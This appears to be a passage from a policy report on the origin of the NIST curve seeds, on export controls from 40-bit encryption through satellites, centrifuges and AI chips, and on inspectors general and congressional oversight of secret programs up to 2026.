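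*A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) reports that supporters of RSA were already claiming in the early 1990s that the NSA had put a back door in an earlier signature method. The best available story about the curves' seeds is that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made them from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgot the exact words. After he died in 2023, enthusiasts kept trying phrases that might reproduce the seeds.

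In October 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its Claude models had found where the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from. An ordinary random number generator, started from the time on a computer's clock, had produced them (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Valsorda reproduced the result with his own program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). For P-256, the most widely used curve, the clock read 01:52:34 Greenwich time on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd that the generator produced.

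This leaves little room for a rigged choice. Even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had only about a billion options. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a rare weakness, but it would have needed about a trillion times as many options. A billion would be enough to find a more common weakness, but Koblitz and Menezes had argued that public researchers were unlikely to have missed such a weakness for so many years.

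The NSA published about half of the suitable seeds the generator produced, and Valsorda could not find out why it skipped the rest. The origin of one seed for another family of curves is also unknown, according to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026).

The discovery is weak evidence of how far ahead the NSA was. If the agency had known in 1997 how to break every elliptic curve, it would not have needed to choose a weak one, and its seeds would look just as innocent. The origin of the seeds stayed unknown for 29 years, longer than any idea in the table, but this gave the NSA no advantage and mostly damaged confidence in a sound standard. A short note in the agency's files could have prevented that damage.

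AI models are also finding new attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped them to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affects systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Anthropic published both, but an intelligence agency that found the same attacks with a similar model could keep them secret, as GCHQ did with its attack on Soliloquy.

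## Export controls from encryption to AI chips, 1976–2026

In the 1980s and 1990s academics caught up with much of the NSA's mathematics, but American companies still needed the government's permission to sell strong encryption abroad. Governments have similarly restricted exports of satellites, uranium-enrichment centrifuges and, since 2022, the chips that train AI models.

### How a licence works

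Two American departments issue most of the country's export licences. The State Department controls weapons and other military equipment under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, and anything on its Munitions List needs a licence for export to almost every country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Whether one needs a licence depends much more on the buyer.

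Suppose a company wants to sell a precision lathe abroad. It looks the lathe up on the Commerce Department's control list, which describes items by their technical performance and gives the reasons for controlling them, such as nuclear proliferation. The company then checks whether those reasons apply to the buyer's country, so the same lathe might need a licence for China but not for Canada. The buyer's purpose also matters, and a machine that a car factory can buy freely may be restricted if the buyer makes missiles. If the sale needs a licence, the company applies to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Defense, State and Energy departments can review the application, and BIS approves it, refuses it or attaches conditions.

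Both departments also control knowledge. Emailing a controlled blueprint to a foreign factory is an export. The law also treats showing it to a foreign colleague in California as an export to the colleague's own country, unless the colleague is a permanent resident. Neither department controls information that is already public, and both generally exempt university research intended for publication. An engineer may therefore be free to publish a theory but need a licence to explain how to manufacture something based on it.

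### Why licensing is not oversight

Export controls provide very little oversight of classified programs. Licences are required for sending things abroad, which most secret programs do not seek to do. When the government wants to share a secret weapon with an ally, officials in the same executive branch as the program decide whether to allow it. Large arms sales are a partial exception. The president must usually notify Congress of them 15 or 30 days in advance, so members may learn something about a secret weapon, but only once the government wants to sell it.

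Outsiders also have little control over the licensing officials. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change its rules without inviting comments first, as it did in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The act also exempts most of the agency's decisions from the usual judicial review and keeps licence applications confidential. BIS does not always make its own decisions. When it announced a rule on AI chips in November 2026, BIS (2026) said that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff.

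### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

The State Department long classed encryption as a munition. In 1992 it agreed to quickly approve exports of mass-market software with keys no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and the machine that Diffie and Hellman proposed in the 1970s would have tried them all in about a second. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took eight days.

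Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. Getting the stronger version was enough trouble that many Americans used the weaker one too.

Export rules that treated knowledge differently from goods led to odd decisions. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several ciphers, but refused to let him export a floppy disk containing the same code.

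Daniel Bernstein, who later analyzed Soliloquy and Dual EC, wrote a cipher called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued. In 1996 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, much as Stanford's lawyer had suspected in 1977. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, but withdrew its decision so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. The government relaxed the rules before they heard it, and the case ended in 2003. Like the *Progressive* case, it left no binding ruling on whether officials can require a licence to publish a dangerous technical idea.

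President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list in 1996. In January 2000, Commerce let companies sell most products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. By then the limits were becoming less effective. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, and a civil liberties group had spent less than $250,000 to build a machine that broke 56-bit DES in 56 hours.

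Weak keys remained in use long after the limits ended. Many web servers kept the old export option so that they could communicate with old foreign browsers. In March 2015 researchers in Europe and at Microsoft disclosed an attack called FREAK, which worked as follows:

- An attacker intercepts a browser's opening message and changes it to request an export-grade key.
- The server sends a 512-bit key, and a flawed browser accepts it without having asked for it.
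- The attacker breaks the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing.
- The attacker can then read or alter the traffic for as long as the server keeps using that key.

More than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable at first, including the NSA's. The Logjam attack, disclosed two months later, exploited the same export limits.

The limits probably helped the NSA for a while, because most people used whatever encryption came with American products. But the limits could not keep the mathematics secret or stop foreigners from writing strong software. Outsiders can't tell how much intelligence the agency gained. Some of the harm fell on people using the web 15 years after the limits had ended.

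### Satellites

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American communications satellite crashed seconds after launch. The satellite's manufacturer, Loral, helped the Chinese investigate and gave them technical advice without a licence. Congress feared such advice would improve Chinese missiles, so it put communications satellites and their parts on the Munitions List from March 1999, even when foreign companies sold similar technology. Under these rules, Bigelow Aerospace, which was testing inflatable spacecraft, had to pay for guards in Russia to watch over a metal stand that its lawyer compared to a coffee table.

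A 2007 survey by the Air Force and Commerce estimated that the industry lost about $600 million a year in sales in 2003–2006. A later Commerce survey estimated total losses of $1 billion to $2 billion for 2009–2012. The Aerospace Industries Association, which wanted looser rules, claimed $21 billion for 1999–2009, more than three times as much per year as the 2007 survey estimated. It also said that the American share of satellite exports had fallen from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. The new rule cannot explain all of that decline, because it began in 1999 and the association measured from 1995. Demand for satellites also slumped around 2001, and European manufacturers had become stronger. Even the official estimates relied on answers from companies that had reason to blame the rule.

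Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, began advertising satellites with no controlled American parts, so Chinese rockets could launch them. China also built its own communications satellites, and in 2007 it launched one it had sold to Nigeria. The rule probably cost China many launch customers, but it did not stop its rockets from improving. In 2012 the Defense and State departments told Congress that most communications satellites could safely return to Commerce's list. Congress allowed this in January 2013, and the change took effect in 2014, but sales to China remain banned.

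### Centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the center. Thousands of connected centrifuges can make bomb material using far less electricity than the Manhattan Project's factories did.

The Soviet Union was ahead of the West in centrifuge technology. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist held prisoner there, helped develop a simple centrifuge with a rotor that balanced on a needle. After his release in 1956, he found that Western researchers were behind, and in 1958–1960 he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia. Soviet engineers opened a full-scale centrifuge plant in the early 1960s, roughly a decade before Western Europe had its first working plants in the 1970s.

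Zippe's 1960 final report was unclassified. That year the American government classified further centrifuge work and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same. The basic design was already public, so secrecy could protect only later improvements.

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch company that worked for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company. He translated secret documents on Urenco's newest centrifuges, copied designs and left for Pakistan in December 1975. His agents then bought parts in Europe, often legally, because control lists covered whole centrifuges but omitted many components. Britain restricted inverters, which control the speed of the motors, only after a member of Parliament asked about a Pakistani order in 1978, and by then some had already left the country.

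Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium by the early 1980s. A. Q. Khan's network later supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya, and in October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

Controls did not stop Pakistan, but buying the technology did not guarantee success. Iran obtained designs and parts in 1987 but did not enrich uranium in a group of centrifuges at Natanz until 2006. Libya never had a working plant. Export controls probably caused some of these delays, though weak engineering and changing political priorities did too. The physicist Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that small teams in many countries could build basic centrifuges with little foreign help, which would make controls on parts less useful than they seem.

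### From chips to models and back

Advanced chips should be easier to control than encryption or centrifuge parts because only a few factories can make them, and those factories depend on machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese companies. Even so, the rules have changed often.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to send the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China |
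| November 2023 | BIS closes loopholes and covers Chinese companies' branches in other countries |
| January 2025 | BIS issues worldwide rules on chips and on some AI models |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the January rules |
| January 2026 | BIS relaxes its policy on selling some chips to China |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in data centers abroad |

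The 2023 changes came after Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just inside the original limits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the changes as an effort to restrict both China's chip purchases and its own chip production.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend export controls to AI models through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. The rule required a licence to export weights that the developer kept private if training had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, could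 do that much work in three months at typical efficiency.

The rule did not cover published model weights, so a developer could in principle avoid it by publishing them. The rule therefore did more to protect companies' secrets than to keep powerful models from reaching other countries.

In May 2025, after protests from companies and allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework. The control on weights stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Older rules remained in force throughout. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' branches abroad, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

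BIS had meanwhile made some sales to China easier. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips. A company could send China and Macau no more than half as many of a given chip as it sold for use in the United States. An outside laboratory had to test every shipment, and buyers had to screen people who used the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

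### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use advanced chips without importing them, by renting chips in countries such as Malaysia over the internet. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center that the exporter knows will provide significant computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Data centers that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence.

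Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. This equals about 760 H100s, which would need roughly ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A Chinese developer could still rent enough computing power for experiments or a small model, but not enough in one place to train a frontier model. Operators must combine the totals for data centers that they have linked into one system. A developer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected sites, though training one model across them would be difficult.

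The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

Smuggling is a separate problem, and Congress can investigate how well officials enforce export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). House investigators had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours two days earlier. At the Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to know why the government had let Nvidia put national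 security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### The 2027 defense bill

Congress is also close to putting stricter chip controls into law. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that the Senate version contained Senator Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act. On 3 December, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip measures for the final bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

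Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three measures that had not yet become law on 4 December:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and similar ones to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips they send abroad.
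- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, and would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules.

The 30-day window resembles the one the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had. But since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling, Congress can block such decisions only by passing a measure that the president can veto.

### How much have the controls delayed China?

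Chinese developers have far fewer AI chips than American developers do. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has roughly 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye work for Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the capacity of such sites from satellite images, cooling equipment and public documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site's capacity as the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips in November 2026 and projects 141,000 by early 2028, which would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's present capacity.

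Comparing two sites can mislead, since China may spread its chips over more places, but the totals are also lopsided. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is one of the main shortages. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei has also put off selling its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

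Export controls cannot explain the whole gap between American and Chinese AI chips, because Nvidia was well ahead before the controls of October 2022. But they have made the gap harder to close. American rules cut Huawei off from its main Taiwanese chipmaker in 2020, and the later controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That suggests the controls set China's hardware back by roughly two or three years. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China under the relaxed policy, according to Faisal. Hart's *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers have avoided American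 chips even where licences exist, which gives Huawei a larger home market.

The delay in AI models looks much shorter. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) places China "at the frontier of the global model race". It counts more than 24 gigawatts of Chinese data center capacity, against 56 in the United States, but this includes ordinary computing as well as AI. Parekh (2026), in the personal newsletter *AI*, puts the American lead in models at three to six months and suggests it could grow to nine.

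According to Parekh, Chinese developers stay so close with so few chips by using smuggled chips, renting chips abroad, and training their models on the outputs of American ones. Scarcity has also made some companies more efficient. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes how they serve more users with each chip. It also reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a new model at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, which still relied on Western hardware to answer most requests. The November 2026 rule is too recent to have had much effect on models, so the gap could widen in 2027.

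### Military AI at home

None of these chip rules requires anyone to report what a classified American program is doing. The armed forces can buy chips and run models inside the United States without an export licence. The 2025 control on model weights would not have changed this, since it applied only to models sent abroad or to foreigners.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including the results of safety tests, wherever they planned to use the models. But the reports went to the executive branch, not to Congress or the public, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

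The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy group, argues in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* that the 2027 defense bill should include legal and ethical limits on military AI. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Defense to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These requirements would help the Pentagon supervise its suppliers but would not necessarily increase outside oversight of the Pentagon itself. The Chip Security Act would not fill that gap, because its tracking rules cover chips sent abroad, not those in classified data centers at home.

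## Inspectors general and intelligence committees, 1978–2026

In the United States, inspectors general and the intelligence committees mainly oversee secret programs. In the main cases since 1978, people inside the agencies sometimes found serious problems within months, but the public and even most of Congress usually did not hear about them for years.

### Inspectors general enter the secret agencies

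The Inspector General Act of 1978 placed inspectors general in twelve departments and agencies. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and they mostly choose what to investigate. They report to Congress twice a year. If they find an especially serious problem, the agency head has seven days to send their report to Congress.

When Congress put inspectors general in federal agencies in 1978, it left out the CIA and the Defense Department, which had opposed the idea. It added the Defense Department in 1982, but the CIA kept an in-house inspector, like the one who reviewed MKULTRA in 1963. In November 1986 the public learned that the Reagan administration had secretly sold missiles to Iran, and that officials had spent some of the proceeds on rebels in Nicaragua. Congressional investigators found that the CIA's inspector had missed key facts, which showed how weak the position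 was. In 1989 Congress gave the agency an inspector general whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. A 2010 law created another for the whole intelligence community, to examine work that crosses agency lines.

An agency head who halts an inquiry on security grounds has to explain the decision to Congress.

| Inspector general | Year of the law | Who can stop an inquiry | What Congress must receive |
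|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 1982 | Secretary of Defense | The inspector's notice within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons within another 30 |
| CIA | 1989 | CIA director | The director's reasons within 7 days |
| Intelligence community | 2010 | Director of National Intelligence | The director's reasons within 7 days |

Congress can object to such a decision but can reverse it only by passing a law or withholding money. The rule at least leaves a written record, which may not exist when an inspector is simply kept off a program's access list. Inspectors cannot demand the records of a program they have never heard of. The Pentagon's inspector general was able to confirm that Timber Wind was overclassified partly because outsiders already knew about the program.

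A president can also dismiss an inspector general. Since 2008 the law has required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice with reasons, and since 2022 those reasons must be detailed and specific to the case. In September 2019 Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, told the House intelligence committee about a whistleblower's complaint that the acting Director of National Intelligence was withholding. The complaint concerned President Trump's dealings with Ukraine and led to his first impeachment. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020 and put him on leave for the 30-day notice period.

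### The Gang of Eight

Covert actions are operations to influence events abroad in which the government hides its role. The president normally has to report them to both intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that a 1980 law made an exception that lets the president tell only the "Gang of Eight" in extraordinary circumstances affecting vital American interests. The eight are the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee and the two party leaders in each chamber. They are a different group from the defense committee leaders who hear about waived SAPs.

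Agencies also brief a "Gang of Four", the leaders of the two intelligence committees, on sensitive programs that are not covert actions. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013) describes these briefings as generally oral. Unlike Gang of Eight briefings, they have no basis in statute.

Representative Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained in 2006 that members of the Gang of Eight "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss what they hear with colleagues. The ban on discussion seems to be mostly a custom. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*, congressional researchers found that arguably no statute stops committee leaders from sharing the information with their own members. Since 2010 the president has had to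 give the other members a general description of what the leaders heard.

### The reconnaissance office's billions

In August 1994, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee announced that the NRO was building a headquarters in Virginia for more than $300 million. They had reviewed the NRO's budget for years but said they had only just learned the full cost. Work had begun about four years earlier, with a contractor, Rockwell, posing as the owner. The NRO had spread the cost across its budget instead of listing the building as one project. NRO officials replied that they had given the committees the information. A joint Pentagon and CIA review found no intention to mislead Congress but criticized how the NRO had presented the costs.

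A year later, congressional staff found that the NRO had also built up more than $1 billion in unspent money. The final count was close to $4 billion. Managers had asked for money long before their satellites needed it, the satellites had fallen behind schedule, and different parts of the office kept separate accounts. The money had not been stolen, but nobody had kept track of the total. In February 1996 the CIA's director and the Secretary of Defense removed the NRO's director and deputy director. The NRO merged its accounting systems, and Congress took back some of the money.

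This was one of the committees' clearer successes. Their staff could find the problem by adding up figures, without judging whether a satellite would work or an operation was legal, and Congress could respond by cutting the budget. Even so, outsiders took years to notice the offices, which covered a million square feet and stood beside a busy road.

### Warrantless surveillance

On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect some international calls and emails of people in the United States without the court orders that a 1978 law required. The agency also collected records of who had contacted whom.

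Joel Brenner became the NSA's inspector general in April 2002 but did not gain access to the program until August, ten months after it began. A draft report from his old office, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, gives two explanations for the delay. The NSA's top lawyer said the president would not allow access sooner. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, thought it would have been inappropriate to admit an inspector before anyone knew whether the program would last.

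Brenner could then check whether analysts were following the president's orders, but not whether the orders were legal, because the White House refused to show him the Justice Department's legal opinion. Government lawyers found the legal flaw. Jack Goldsmith, who in late 2003 took over the office that had written the opinion, concluded that parts of the program had no adequate legal basis. In March 2004 several senior officials prepared to resign, and Bush changed the program.

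The leaders of the intelligence committees had known about the surveillance since October 2001. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he could not evaluate the program without consulting staff or experts. Rockefeller kept a sealed copy as proof that he had objected but took the matter no further.

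The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, more than four years after it began. In January 2007 the administration put the remaining surveillance under a secret court. Congress legalized much of it in 2008 and ordered the inspectors general to review the program. In July 2009 five of them reported that most of the intelligence officials they interviewed struggled to name specific successes. The CIA's inspector general found that too few of its working-level staff had been allowed into the program to make full use of it.

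Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence in 2009, told the Senate committee that neither this program nor the CIA's detention program was a covert action, so neither qualified for notice limited to the Gang of Eight. The Federation of American Scientists noted that public statements about the detention program conflicted on this point.

Telling more members would have helped only up to a point. The NSA went on collecting records of most Americans' phone calls under secret court orders, with the full intelligence committees' knowledge. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that people would be shocked by how the government was interpreting the law, but secrecy rules stopped them from explaining why. The collection ended in 2015, two years after Snowden revealed it.

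### The CIA inspector general's detention review

After the September 11 attacks, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad. Gul Rahman, a prisoner at one in Afghanistan, died in November 2002, probably of cold. By January 2003 officials had told the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, about the death and an interrogator who had threatened another prisoner with a pistol and a power drill. Helgerson began a review and finished it in May 2004.

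Helgerson found that interrogators had used waterboarding, a form of near-drowning, far more often than the Justice Department had assumed when it approved the technique. They had waterboarded one man 183 times in a month. Helgerson thought the prisoners had provided useful intelligence, but that it was hard to tell how much of it the harsh techniques had produced.

CIA director George Tenet suspended those techniques within about a month. But the Justice Department approved them again in 2005, and the program continued in a reduced form until President Obama ended it in January 2009. The leaders of the intelligence committees could read Helgerson's report in 2004. Most other members had to wait until September 2006, when Bush publicly acknowledged the prisons, and the public could not read most of the report until August 2009.

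In 2007 Hayden, by then the CIA's director, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office after officers complained that the office treated them unfairly. Helgerson kept his job but agreed to some changes in how his office worked. Hayden had not blocked any investigation, so he did not have to send Congress a statement of reasons.

### The Senate study and the search of its computers

In December 2007 the New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Senate intelligence committee staff began reading the written records instead, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study. The CIA insisted that the staff work in a building it had leased, on computers it supplied. The staff reviewed more than six million pages.

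The committee approved the study in December 2012 and published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, more than 12 years after the CIA took its first important prisoner. The committee counted 119 detainees, including at least 26 whom the CIA should not have held under its own rules. It concluded that the harsh techniques were ineffective for getting intelligence and that the CIA had misled the White House, Congress and its own inspector general. The CIA admitted serious mistakes but maintained that the program had produced valuable intelligence. Most of the committee's Republicans rejected the study, and the committee had not interviewed the CIA officers involved.

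A year after the Senate Intelligence Committee published the summary of its study of CIA detention and interrogation, Congress limited all agencies to the interrogation methods in an Army manual. The full study, of about 6,700 pages, is still secret.

While the committee was trying to publish its report, CIA officials searched the part of the computer network reserved for the committee because they suspected that committee staff had obtained an internal CIA review that the agency had not meant to give them. The CIA's director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders about the search in January 2014. When Senator Dianne Feinstein, the chairman, made it public in March, Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked into the committee's computers.

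The CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, took until July to establish that five CIA employees had gained improper access. He also found no factual basis for the agency's report to the Justice Department that committee staff might have committed a crime. Brennan apologized, but a review board he appointed recommended no punishment for the five. Buckley left in January 2015, and the CIA did not have another Senate-confirmed inspector general until 2021.

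### The case for and against relying on inspectors general

Courts and Congress both provided weak oversight in these cases. In *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* (2012), the legal scholar Shirin Sinnar lists some of the reasons: plaintiffs often cannot prove that a secret program affected them, the government can invoke state secrets, and members of Congress have trouble getting information. Inspectors general avoid some of these problems because they have clearances and work inside the agencies.

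A year later, Sinnar's *Protecting Rights from Within?* compared several inspector general reviews, including those of warrantless surveillance, CIA detention and national security letters. These letters let the FBI demand customer records from companies without a judge's approval. In 2006, Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to review their use. Within a year, the inspector general found that agents had broken the rules and that the FBI had underreported how many letters it sent. The FBI then tightened its procedures.

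The Homeland Security inspector general's review of Maher Arar's case achieved much less. In 2002, American officials had sent Arar, a Canadian engineer, to Syria, where he was tortured. The review took more than four years, partly because officials disputed the inspector's access to documents and witnesses, and the first public version was very short.

Sinnar argues that the best reviews revealed what agencies had done and changed their procedures. They did much less to compensate victims or hold senior officials responsible for policies those officials had approved. The reviews depended on an inspector willing to push the agency, and on Congress or the press to use the findings. Sinnar (2015), in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive*, found that other watchdogs inside the executive branch also varied in effectiveness. A civil rights office struggled for influence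 under several administrations, while a neglected civil liberties board became more effective after Snowden's leaks.

Relying on inspectors general makes most sense when an agency has broken a clear rule. Helgerson could compare what interrogators did with what the lawyers had approved. Brenner had a harder problem, because the rules were in doubt and he was not allowed to read the legal argument for them. An inspector who cannot publish also depends on the people he is investigating to act on his findings. Tenet acted on Helgerson's for a while, but the program continued for more than four years after the review.

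### Britain's committee

Britain has no close equivalent of these inspectors general, but independent commissioners inspect the agencies' use of surveillance powers. Since 2018, judges have also had to approve the most intrusive warrants. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, created in 1994, has nine members from both houses. The prime minister appointed them until 2013, when Parliament took over, but it can choose only from the prime minister's nominees. Ministers can withhold information from the committee, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports.

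The committee's work on detention was also late. In 2007 it found no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in the secret transfer of prisoners to countries where they might be tortured. In 2018 it reported 232 occasions on which British officers had supplied questions for detainees they knew or suspected were being mistreated. The committee ended its inquiry early because the government would not let it question officers who had been junior at the time.

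A prime minister can also delay publication. Boris Johnson received the committee's report on Russian interference in October 2019 but did not approve its release before the December election, and it came out in July 2020. American presidents have similar influence over classified reports, though they do not choose who may sit on the Senate committee. The Senate's detention summary took two years to reach the public.

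### The dismissals of 2025

On 24 January 2025 President Trump fired 17 inspectors general with identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". The firings covered all but two cabinet departments, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings* (Shane, 2025) reported that the Defense Department's inspector general was among those fired.

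Eight of the inspectors general Trump had fired sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that he had probably broken the law by giving Congress neither notice nor proper reasons, but she refused to reinstate them. She called the failure "a statutory violation, not a structural breach" in the ruling quoted by Government Executive (2025). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records her earlier concern that Trump could put any reinstated inspectors on leave and then dismiss them again. Reyes postponed their claim for back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a case about Rebecca Slaughter, a fired member of the Federal Trade Commission.

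On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Trump could fire Commissioner Slaughter and the heads of similar agencies without cause, overturning a 90-year-old precedent (Birle, 2026, *Supreme Court expands Trump's power to fire officials at independent agencies*). The ruling affected inspectors general less than commissioners, because Congress had never required cause for dismissing an inspector general. But judges are now less likely to uphold a law that requires it, which is the kind of structural protection that *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) calls for.

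### Who has the job now

By 2026 Trump had removed about 20 inspectors general, and the Senate had confirmed eight of his nominees, including those for the Defense Department, the CIA and the intelligence community. Most of the other Senate-confirmed posts were vacant, according to *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an Executive Functions essay by Goldsmith, now a law professor. He argues that the vacancies may be better than filling the posts with Trump's nominees, because most of the confirmed inspectors have ties to the administration. Career officials run most of the vacant offices, since a 2022 law generally limits acting inspectors to people who already work in an inspector general's office.

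Events at the Pentagon support his argument only in part. In December 2025 a career official serving as acting inspector general completed a very critical report on Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, for official business. The leaders of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for it. The acting inspector general's Senate-confirmed successor, Platte Moring, froze a staff proposal to review how the military chose targets in its attacks on boats suspected of carrying drugs. Moring wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review could become "highly political".

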